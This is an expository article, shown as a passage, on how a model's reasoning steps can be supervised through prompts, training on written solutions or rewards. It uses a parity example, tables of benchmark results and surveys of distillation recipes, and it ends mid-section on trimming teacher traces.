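# Supervised reasoning paths and free-form chain-of-thought in large language models

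## What it means to supervise a model's reasoning path

A large language model can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first. The text between the question and the final answer is a chain of thought, and the sequence of steps for a particular problem is a reasoning path. A reasoning path is supervised when people decide what the steps should be, by telling the model what to write, showing it finished solutions, or grading each step. If the model chooses its own steps without this supervision, the chain of thought is free-form.

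Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise that sum over a huge body of largely human-written text.

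Two further kinds of training usually follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same sum on a smaller set of chosen examples, each with a prompt and a response. The training program normally leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce responses rather than prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, called rollouts, rather than from supplied responses. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

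Finding parity, whether a count is even or odd, is a small problem that shows how the kinds of supervision differ. The list 1, 0, 1, 1 contains three 1s, so the answer is "odd". One reasoning path records the parity so far after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd. The last entry is the answer. Another path records only whether each digit is a 1: yes, no, yes, yes. Every entry is true, but the 1s still have to be counted at the end. Zhang and Ding (2024), in *Supervised Chain of Thought*, use nearly the same pair of paths, with target words in place of 1s. They call the rule that fixes what to write at each step a step template.

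### Why written steps help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. One common model with 7 billion parameters has 28 layers, and the 32-billion version has 64. A layer can use what the layers below it computed, for this token and for earlier ones, but not what the layers above it computed. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do in sequence, each using the result of the last, before it produces the next token. A longer question hardly raises that limit.

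A model can get around its fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps, because each token it produces at the top layer becomes input to the bottom layer on the next run. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that this is the only route from later layers to earlier ones in a standard transformer. On the useful parity path, the word "even" after the third digit contains everything the fourth step needs from the first three, so the model only has to combine "even" with a 1.

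Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved this formally in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision must answer immediately, it can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve in parallel. If it can first write T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, provided its internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the input. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist but leaves open whether training will find them, which is the subject of much of the argument over supervision.

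To find how tight the limit is in a real model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that can run between one written token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound is 11,662 operations at the maximum text length, and doubling the length adds only 20. A single addition or multiplication is less than a step of reasoning, but a chain this long still leaves room for a good deal of unwritten work, surely including a four-digit parity problem.

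Parity is in fact a slightly awkward example of the need for steps. Zhang and Ding list it among tasks whose required depth grows with the length of the input, and that is too strong. A transformer with a constant number of layers can compute parity in parallel if its numerical precision grows slowly with the input, and in experiments by Li and colleagues a single layer was enough. Better candidates for problems that really need serial work are those where order matters, such as working out the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects. Most theorists conjecture that no parallel shortcut exists there. (Whether a model can *learn* parity from answers alone is another matter, and the proofs about that come later.)

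Written steps help in roughly the pattern that the depth argument would suggest. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on the same questions under two conditions. In the first, the models had room for little more than the answer, with a limit of 32 or 64 tokens on everything except programming. In the second, they were prompted to reason first and had up to 2,048 tokens. The steps added between 54 and 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH; the largest model went from 39.9% to 93.8% on GSM8K. They added between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice tests that depend more on knowledge. On programming, the largest model gained 23.2 points and the smallest lost 28.7. These are small models by the standards of late 2026. Kurtulush also warns that they may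 have seen the multiple-choice questions in pretraining, which would raise their scores for direct answers, so the near-zero gains on those tests are weaker evidence than the large gains in mathematics.

Generating more text is not enough by itself to improve accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had models print a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, then answer. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps. Asking for the reasoning after the answer did no better. Both results fit the depth argument, since dots carry no intermediate result forward and reasoning that follows the answer cannot affect it.

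### Three places where supervision can enter

Supervising the reasoning path through the prompt takes the least effort because the model itself doesn't change. The person writing the prompt chooses the step template. "Think step by step" leaves that choice to the model, which Zhang and Ding call "unsupervised" chain of thought, while "After each digit, write whether the count of 1s so far is even or odd" specifies the template. The next section covers their experiments on how much the choice of template matters. Worked examples in the prompt can also specify a template by demonstrating it. For most of their arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues put eight solved problems before every question. They also used a parity problem about a coin that some people flip and others leave alone. Their sample solution counts the flips and then notes whether the total is odd, which works just as well as tracking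 parity after each flip.

Training examples supervise the reasoning path if the steps are targets of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The same words "odd, odd, even, odd" can appear in the prompt, where they are only input, or in the response, where training raises the probability of each one. SFT on written solutions puts them in the response. The solutions may come from people or from another model, usually a stronger one. Training on a model's solutions is called distillation. Both kinds of solution are much harder to obtain than question-and-answer pairs alone.

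Supervision can also come through the reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward grades each step. An "outcome reward model" is a learned grader that scores every token, but its training labels, as Lambert describes them, record only whether the final answer was right. The same label is copied onto every token of the solution, so an error in the middle of a solution with a correct answer goes unmarked. A process reward model learns from labels on the steps themselves, typically correct, neutral or incorrect. The path also counts as supervised when these labels are generated without a human reader, for example by having the model complete a half-finished path many times and measuring how often it reaches the right answer.

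"Unsupervised" is thus a relative term, and here it describes only the reasoning steps. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without any SFT beforehand. Nobody constrained the content of its reasoning or specified, demonstrated or graded its steps, but the model was supervised in other ways. It started from a pretrained model, which had already been trained on a large amount of human text. An automatic check graded every final answer, and a second reward, with the same weight, went to responses that put the reasoning between specified tags.

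### Four training objectives

The differences become exact in symbols. Let x be the question, z the reasoning path and y the correct answer, and let p(y | x) stand for the probability that the model gives to y after reading x. Training for direct answers maximises

log p(y | x)

with no path at all. It asks the model to produce the right answer immediately after the question.

Training on supplied solutions maximises

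log p(z, y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)

where z is the path that a person or another model wrote. It asks for this path, word for word, and then the answer. A different path gets no credit, however good it is. If the supplied solution to the parity problem is "odd, odd, even, odd", a model that would rather count "1, 1, 2, 3" and then answer "odd" has to give up a perfectly sound method.

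A trainer who has answers but no solutions can treat the path as unknown and maximise

log Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every path the model could write. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, work with this objective. It asks that the right answer come out with high probability, by whatever routes. Nobody can compute the sum, because the possible paths are far too many, but its gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) has a convenient form. It is the average of the gradients of log p(z | x) over paths that reach the right answer, with the model's own probabilities as weights. So Phan and colleagues keep one path per problem in memory and have the model sample a new one. If the new path ends in the right answer it replaces the old one, and the model then trains on whichever correct path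 is in memory. Each update looks like SFT, except that the solutions are the model's own.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward

E[r(y′)]

where the model samples a path and then an answer y′, and r scores that answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, the expected reward is just the probability of success, which is the same sum over paths as before without the logarithm. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, spell out what the logarithm does: it divides each problem's gradient by the model's success rate on that problem. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts gets a weight of 100, and one that it solves every other time gets a weight of 2. Under plain expected reward both have a weight of 1.

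Actual algorithms fall at various points between the two. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) derived the function of the success probability t that several of them maximise. For the simplest version of REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning method, the function is t itself. Sampling until a correct answer turns up and fine-tuning on it comes close to log t. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, comes close to arcsin √t. The choice of function changes how much hard problems count, but the model picks the steps in every case. Process rewards change that, and they enter the formula when the score depends on the path as well as the answer, with r(z, y′) replacing r(y′).

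### What reaches the model in the parity example

| Kind of supervision | What the model gets for 1, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|
| Step template in the prompt | An instruction to write "even" or "odd" after each digit; its parameters stay as they are |
| Answer as the only target | One target, "odd" |
| Supplied path and answer as targets | Five targets: "odd", "odd", "even", "odd", then the answer "odd" |
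| Known answer, unknown path | A push towards those of its own paths that end in "odd" |
| Outcome reward | One score per rollout: 1 for the answer "odd", 0 for "even" |
| Process reward | A grade for each step it wrote, with or without a score for the answer |

Each of the five targets in the supplied path is easy because it follows from the previous word and one new digit. But SFT teaches the path "yes, no, yes, yes" just as effectively. After that path, the model must still do the whole count in one step to produce the final target, "odd", and the four words it has learned to write do little to help.

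An outcome reward misses errors in the path in a different way, because it scores only the final answer. With two possible answers, a model that cannot do the count in one go still gets the full reward about half the time by guessing. Mistakes can also cancel. The path "odd, even, odd, odd" wrongly changes state on the 0 and wrongly keeps it on the last 1, but it ends in "odd" and scores 1. Over many different lists of digits, writing the running state earns a clearly higher average reward than guessing, because it gives the right answer nearly every time. But this difference shows up in the scores only if the model sometimes writes the running state without being told to.

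A process reward catches both mistakes on that path, but it can miss a path whose steps are correct but useless. Lambert notes that step labels tend to record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether it advances the solution. Every step in "yes, no, yes, yes" is correct, so a grader that checks only for correctness would give it full marks. To score it lower, the grader would need criteria for what each step should accomplish, which for parity means already having the step template.

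## The case for specifying the steps in the prompt

Anyone with a good step template can write it into the prompt. Whether that helps depends on what the model would have written without it. Much of the early work on chain-of-thought prompting involved removing parts of the prompt to see what the model could still do.

### From eight examples to none

Wei and colleagues used worked examples to more than double the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models of 2022 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. The style of the examples mattered less than one might expect. When three of the researchers each wrote steps for the same example problems, every version far outperformed examples without steps on word problems.

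Researchers call a prompt with examples few-shot and a prompt without them zero-shot. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and put the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, set the results for one GPT-3 model side by side. On GSM8K it scored 12.5% when it answered immediately, 40.7% with the one sentence and 46.9% with hand-written examples. On joining the last letters of several words, the three figures were 0.2%, 57.6% and 59.0%. A sentence with no information about either task thus achieved most of what the examples did. (It could also backfire. On a test of everyday common sense, it lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 64.6%.)

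Zhang and colleagues then automated the writing of examples. Their method, Auto-CoT, groups the test questions into clusters by similarity, picks a short, typical question from each cluster and has the model solve it after the prompt "Let's think step by step". It then puts these solutions, unchecked and sometimes wrong, before every new question. These examples did at least as well as hand-written ones on all ten test sets. Auto-CoT draws from different clusters because a model's mistakes tend to fall on similar questions. When the researchers chose the examples most similar to the new question, the model often repeated its error. Of 128 arithmetic questions it had first got wrong, it still missed 46.9%, compared with 25.8% when the examples were chosen at random.

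Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, removed the instruction as well. Greedy decoding takes the model's most probable token at every position. Wang and Zhou instead tried each of the ten most probable tokens at the first position and decoded greedily from there, which gave ten responses. One GSM8K problem asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. The greedy response of PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, was $60. The response that started from the tenth-ranked token included the steps and gave the correct answer, $64.

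To choose among the ten without knowing the correct answer, they measured the model's confidence in each final answer. For each token of the answer, they subtracted the runner-up's probability from that of the most likely token, then averaged the differences. The average was 0.029 for the greedy answer, $60, and 0.994 for $64. Choosing by this measure raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2% with only the question in the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt instead raised it to 75.1%.

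Self-consistency, which samples several paths and takes the most common final answer, depends much more on the prompt. With ten paths, it scored 40.6% with the question alone and 85.3% with the zero-shot instruction added. Without the instruction, most paths go straight to an answer, so the most common answer is often wrong.

On familiar problems, then, prompts mostly bring out steps that the model could already write. Wang and Zhou's results on artificial tasks were different. On the coin-flip problem, choosing among ten responses raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. The model wrote out steps but lost track of the coin. On multi-step arithmetic, it tended to calculate from left to right regardless of the correct order. Hand-written examples helped on such tasks by showing the model what to record at each step. The argument for specifying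 the steps rests on this effect, which Wang and Zhou call a "teaching" role.

### Two searches

Zhang and Ding generalized that argument in October 2024. They divide reasoning into a search for a step template, which amounts to choosing an algorithm, and a search for the answer by following that template. Their running example is chess. A model that writes out the board after each move can work out the next legal move from the latest board, but if it writes down only how many pieces are left, it has to reconstruct the position from the whole list of moves every time, and its fixed depth soon makes that impossible.

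They measure how hard the answer is to find by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of possible answers, given the template. A template that carries the right information forward narrows the possibilities at each step. An irrelevant template does not narrow them, so the model gets the answer only by luck.

Tree of thoughts and graph of thoughts help the model find the answer. In tree of thoughts, the model proposes several possible next steps and continues from the most promising, so one bad step doesn't have to ruin the attempt. In graph of thoughts, the model returns to earlier steps and revises them. Both methods can correct a mistake in following a template. But if the model has chosen a template for counting pieces, exploring several ways to count them won't find a legal move. Zhang and Ding conclude that a person who understands the task should supply the template.

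They also offer a formula for the number of templates. Suppose that the model's internal state holds m bits of information about the problem and that each written step can record s of them. The number of possible templates is the number of ways to choose s things from m:

C(m, s) = m! / (s! (m − s)!)

There are 120 templates when m = 10 and s = 3, and about 2.6 × 10²³ when m = 1,000 and s = 10.

This is a heuristic estimate, as Zhang and Ding say. A neural network doesn't store its information as a list of separate bits for a step to copy, and a step can also record something that depends on many bits at once, such as a sum. Several templates may work equally well, as with parity. Most importantly, models don't search blindly, as Zhang and Ding acknowledge. A model that picked one of 10²³ templates at random would almost never find a good one, but GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in their experiment,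 usually did so without help. The formula makes it plausible that there are many ways to go wrong, but it doesn't show how often a trained model does.

### The ten-task experiment

Zhang and Ding gave GPT-4o ten tasks, such as reversing a list, adding long numbers and sorting, with 50 problems for each. The model had no calculator and could not run code. Depending on the condition, it chose its own steps, followed a correct template or followed a deliberately wrong one. They also tested tree of thoughts and graph of thoughts, in which the model again chose its own steps. The table gives the share of problems solved for five of the tasks and the mean over all ten.

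| Task | Free steps | Tree of thoughts | Graph of thoughts | Correct template | Wrong template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Stack manipulation | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Addition | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Mean of ten tasks | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

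GPT-4o is long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. The inference from them is still worth checking, because people make the same argument about newer models.

The last column has the most dramatic results but is probably the least informative. GPT-4o seldom chose a bad template on tasks this simple, so Zhang and Ding wrote bad ones and told the model to follow them. The score of 0.00 on sorting shows how much a bad instruction can hurt performance, but it isn't evidence that the model would have chosen such a template on its own.

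The model sometimes chose a template that left out information it needed. On one sorting problem, it noted "swap" or "no swap" for each pair of numbers but never wrote out the partly sorted list, so it had no list to continue sorting from. But it found a correct template more than 90% of the time on the simplest class of tasks and 84% of the time on the hardest class, which includes addition, multiplication and sorting.

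On the four tasks of the hardest class, the mean score was 0.54 with free steps and 0.79 with correct templates. If GPT-4o did as well with a correct template it found itself as with one Zhang and Ding supplied, and always failed without one, it would have scored 0.84 × 0.79, or about 0.66. By this rough estimate, bad templates would account for about half of the gap between 0.54 and 0.79. The other half would have to come from errors in carrying out correct templates, which explicit instructions apparently also reduce.

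The graph of thoughts scores suggest the same thing. On sorting, the method's score rose from 0.36 to 0.80, most of the way to the correct template's 0.90, although according to Zhang and Ding the choice of template did not improve. On addition, both search methods beat the correct template, but only by two or three problems out of 50, which could easily be chance. Multiplication provides the strongest evidence for supplying the steps, since no other method scored above 0.20.

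Models did better with a correct template than with free-form steps on all ten tasks, which is a fair reason to supply one if you have it. The experiment is much weaker evidence that models fail at reasoning *mainly* because they can't find the right steps.

### Examples for models that already write steps

Newer models learn during training to write out steps, and worked examples now slightly hurt the performance of some of them. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models on GSM8K: Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics; Qwen2.5, a general model with strong reasoning scores; and Llama 3.1, a general model without an emphasis on reasoning. For each type of example, the table gives the best accuracy across prompts with 1 to 16 examples.

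| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Human-written examples | The model's own solutions as examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Mathstral lost almost ten points when its prompt included human-written solutions from GSM8K's training set. When the examples were its own correct solutions, it lost almost nothing compared with the zero-shot instruction. The drop therefore probably came from having to imitate someone else's style and format, which is also how Pushkin and colleagues explain it. Llama still needed some guidance. In one problem that they reproduce, it starts with a wrong answer, reaches the right one partway through and then returns to the wrong one.

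These results come from 2024 models tested on a single set of easy problems, but *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reached much the same conclusion. It found that in recent strong models, examples mainly align the output format, and the models tend to ignore the reasoning in them. Weaker models may still benefit.

Neither result is strong evidence against Zhang and Ding. Models like Mathstral have been trained heavily to write out solutions to school mathematics, so another example adds nothing new. Specified steps should matter where the person writing the prompt has knowledge that the model lacks. The largest tests of this now involve agents.

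### Written procedures for agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. An agent's skill is a document of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that the agent can open when a task needs it. Unlike the instruction to write "even" or "odd" after each digit, most skills specify only the parts of the procedure that an expert cares about and leave the rest of the reasoning to the model.

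*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, on 87 tasks with and without skills that experts had written or selected. Skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. One task was to identify stations at risk of flooding from river data. Without a skill, agents improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls for fitting it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. Over all tasks, skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. These differences are roughly what one would expect if skills supply knowledge that pretraining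 covers thinly.

The average probably overstates the benefit of skills, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the top quarter by quality.

Agents did badly with procedures they wrote themselves. For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues had the model write a skill in one session and made it available in a fresh one. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill at all. This drop overstates how bad the skills were, because in 10 of the 12 runs they audited for two of the agents, the agent never opened the skill in the second session. For the third agent, writing the skill sometimes got in the way of doing the task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the same benchmark. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment management, is a better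 test of the skills' content because agents loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of runs (excluding the model Phi-4). Their accuracy still rarely improved.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, instead had six models rewrite skills written by human experts thirty times in a row. They told the models to find problems and improve the document, but gave them no tasks or results to work from. Each model then worked with its own rewrites. On SkillsBench, the mean pass rate fell from 40.2% to 25.7%, with about half of that loss coming after the first rewrite. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about what the models scored with no skill.

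To find out what the rewrites had lost, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic, without seeing the expert's version. They split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries and blocks of code, and used another model to judge which of the ten skills contained each item. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten skills remained, compared with 23.1% of those found in none. Restoring the lost items that the model never wrote by itself recovered 8.8 points on SkillsBench, while restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4.

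This is the strongest recent evidence for specifying steps, but it supports a narrower claim, that an expert's instructions help most where they differ from what the model would have written. Guo and colleagues gained another 4.8 points just by marking those passages in the original skill and asking the agent to copy them unchanged into its plan.

However, models don't always write worse procedures than people. *SkillChain* (2026) describes shopping assistants whose self-evolved skills contained about twice as many specific constraints as the hand-written ones, including edge cases that people had left out. The extra constraints also made it harder for a response to satisfy every constraint. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that retrieving skills from a large collection and refining them raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0,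 a set of command-line tasks with no expert skills attached. On SkillsBench, the gains from skills shrank when agents had to find the right skill in such a collection.

### When to specify the steps

Specifying the steps helps if the author of the prompt knows a sound procedure and the model would not follow it unaided. The flood task meets both conditions. When the model would already take the right steps, instructions are mostly unnecessary. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that some human-written skills covered what agents could already do, and that agents rarely opened others and could do without them.

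Instructions do harm when they displace a better method. On 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, pass rates were lower with skills, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared the runs and found that some skills prescribed heavy optimisation where something simpler would have worked, while others suppressed a direct approach that the model was better at. Some sent the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), a study of skill files, reports that on a separate benchmark of software tasks, many skills helped little and some lowered performance because their guidance conflicted with the project at hand.

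Giving too much detail is another risk. In SkillsBench, compact skills added 19.0 points, standard-length skills added 21.5, and the most comprehensive skills added 0.7, although only five tasks were in that group.

Zhang and Ding themselves advise leaving the model to its own heuristics unless you are reasonably sure of the steps. A template has to beat whatever the model would have chosen, which gets harder as models improve. One possible check before writing a template, based on the method of Guo and colleagues, is to have the model draft the procedure from a description of the task and see what an expert would add or correct. Those additions and corrections are most worth putting in the prompt.

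## The case for training on written solutions

A step template guides a model only while it is in the prompt. SFT on written solutions changes the model's parameters, so the model can later take the same kind of steps when given only the question. The best argument for this training is about how much a model can learn from one example.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. If it trains on an outcome reward, a batch of 16 rollouts will include a correct one about 1.6% of the time. In every other batch, all the rollouts score zero, so a near miss scores the same as nonsense. A written solution gives the model a target at every token, including at the step where it would have gone wrong, even if it could not have found the answer alone. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 solutions totalling about 4.7 million tokens, which is roughly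 4,700 targets per problem, whereas an outcome reward provides one number per rollout.

The target tokens don't all count equally. The model computes a raw score for every possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. If it gives the target token probability p, training pushes that token's raw score up with a strength of 1 − p. A target with a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.01, and one with a probability of 5% gets a push of 0.95. Most of the learning therefore happens at tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Some of these are decisive steps in the solution and others only reflect the writer's phrasing, but SFT weights both by the same rule.

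Researchers have not agreed on how to fix this. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of methods that change the weight of individual tokens. Some keep only the tokens with the highest loss, while another keeps only those the model already gives a high probability. One leaves the reasoning out of the loss and trains only on the answer.

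### From human explanations to distillation

The first written solutions came from people. In 2017 Ling and colleagues worked on generating explanations for algebra word problems, and GSM8K followed in 2021 with human-written solutions. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) describes other projects from these years. Rajani and colleagues found that training a small GPT model on human explanations made it better at commonsense questions. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on full solutions to competition mathematics, but accuracy stayed low.

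Nye and colleagues trained models to write "scratchpads", the intermediate computations in running a program, before giving the result. Scratchpads are closer to a step template than to an explanation, because the state of a program after each line is a matter of fact. Anil and colleagues found that a model trained on scratchpads and also shown them in its prompt did much better on problems longer than those in training. Ordinary fine-tuning brought no such improvement.

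Huang and Chang saw two limits to all this work. Solutions take effort to collect, and a model trained on a single dataset may pick up its quirks instead of learning to reason. Distillation removes much of the first limit, since a large model can generate thousands of solutions. Several groups distilled reasoning into smaller models in 2022, and in 2023 Hsieh and colleagues trained small models on a large model's rationales as well as its answers. The method spread quickly once users could see the long reasoning traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek itself released smaller models trained to reason using only SFT on such traces.

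### Building the training set

Most recipes start with far more questions than they need. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 from 16 sources, mainly competition mathematics but also science olympiads, crosswords and Stanford's qualifying exams in probability. They dropped faulty entries and every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question within it, favouring questions with long solutions, until they had 1,000. They later trained the larger of the two Qwen models, so the filter had kept questions on which it would probably seldom earn an outcome reward, although a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model would always fail.

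In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected problems even more strictly. They started with tens of millions, discarded any that DeepSeek-R1 and similar models solved too often, and kept 817.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested such choices separately in more than 1,000 experiments. They typically generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. In mathematics and programming, choosing questions that another model rated as difficult, or answered at length, added about 4 to 6 points over choosing at random. Using more sources did not help. The average was 41.3% with programming questions from the two best sources and 36.4% with questions from the best sixteen.

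Each question then needs a solution. Muennighoff and colleagues took theirs from a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking. A week after publishing, they trained again on the same questions with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The choice of teacher can matter a great deal, but the best problem solver is not necessarily the best teacher. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller model, by 23 points on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Yet Guha and colleagues found that models trained on QwQ-32B's solutions averaged about two points higher than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's.

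Discarding solutions with wrong answers makes little difference. A model that graded the original s1 solutions found only 53.6% of them correct. Guha and colleagues compared training on mathematics solutions that had passed a check by a GPT model with training on the same number chosen at random. The average score was 40.0% with the checked solutions and 41.6% with the random ones. Wrong answers probably cluster on the hardest questions, so filtering for correctness would also remove much of the most useful material. A long solution that ends in a wrong answer may also contain many sound steps.

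Formatting is simple but easy to get wrong. In s1, one special marker opens the reasoning and another opens the answer, and the loss excludes the question, as usual. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, 74% of the examples lost their endings, so the model saw too few examples of stopping. It averaged 20,721 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and solved 30% of the problems. A model trained on complete examples averaged 6,984 tokens and solved 50%. Training took only five passes over the 1,000 examples.

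### A thousand examples or a million

The three recipes differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand.

| | s1 | LIMO | OpenThoughts3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 817 | 1.2 million |
| Model before training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Source of solutions | Gemini Flash Thinking | Several models and human experts | QwQ-32B |
| Solutions with wrong answers | Kept | Removed | Kept |
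| AIME 2024, before and after | 26.7%, 50.0% | 16.5%, 57.1% | 15.0%, 69.0% |
| AIME 2025, after | 26.7% | 44.6% | 53.3% |

The two "before" scores for the same 32B model differ because Muennighoff and colleagues scored one attempt per problem and Ye and colleagues averaged sixteen. LIMO's score for 2025 comes from the project's own page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). (Muennighoff and colleagues also raised s1's 2024 score to 56.7% without further training, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning.)

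Ye and colleagues conclude that a model with enough knowledge from pretraining needs only a few well-chosen demonstrations to reason well. Their best evidence is a comparison with NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems and solutions. Training the same 32B model on 100,000 NuminaMath examples lowered its average over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%, while training on LIMO's 817 examples raised it to 72.8%. They attribute the drop to NuminaMath's uncurated solutions. Mathstral also did worse when its prompt contained human-written examples, possibly for a similar reason.

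More good data may still help. Training on all 59,000 of s1's examples gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, one problem more than the selected 1,000, though the uncertainty is very large with so few problems. A random 1,000 gave 36.7%, four problems fewer than the selected set, so selection probably did help. But Guha and colleagues found that scores kept rising as they went from 316 examples to 31,600, and their final 7B model did better than both 32B models in the table. That model also had a different teacher, so data size alone can't explain its advantage. The most natural reading is that a small set can bring out a lot of ability in a strong model, and a large set can do considerably more.

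### Learning from someone else's partial solution

SFT has a built-in mismatch between training and use, which researchers call exposure bias. In training, the model learns to predict the 500th token of a solution after 499 tokens written by the teacher, but when it solves a new problem, those earlier tokens are its own and may contain mistakes.

Suppose a model has been trained on correct solutions to the parity problem, such as "odd, odd, even, odd" for 1, 0, 1, 1. If it makes a mistake on the second digit and writes "odd, even", then applying the rule correctly to the remaining two 1s will add "odd, even" and give the wrong answer. The training examples never included a false state, so the model has had no practice in noticing one.

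Longer solutions are more likely to contain an error. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and the model never recovers, it completes n steps without an error with probability (1 − ε)^n. At an error rate of 1%, the probability of completing 100 steps without an error is 37%.

Long traces from reasoning models partly make up for this because, unlike polished textbook solutions, they contain mistakes and corrections. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the LIMO model writes that 24 minutes is 0.4 hours, then rechecks the conversion. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on the shortest correct paths never learned to backtrack, and evidence that leaving errors in a trace can help a model learn to correct them. But the errors are the teacher's, and a weaker student may make different ones.

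A trainer can reduce the mismatch by choosing the teacher solutions to which the student assigns the highest probability, or by having the student rewrite the teacher's solutions in its own words. On-policy distillation addresses the mismatch more directly by having the student write the solution and using the teacher's next-token probabilities as the target at each token. The student then learns to continue from its own partial solutions and still gets a learning signal at every token.

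### Trimming the teacher's trace

Reasoning traces often repeat checks and follow dead ends, so a student model may not need the whole trace. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) split traces into steps at blank lines and cut a block out of the middle, removing about 20% of the tokens in the dataset. They compared this with keeping only the start or only the end. The table gives the mean score over AIME 2024, MATH and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond.

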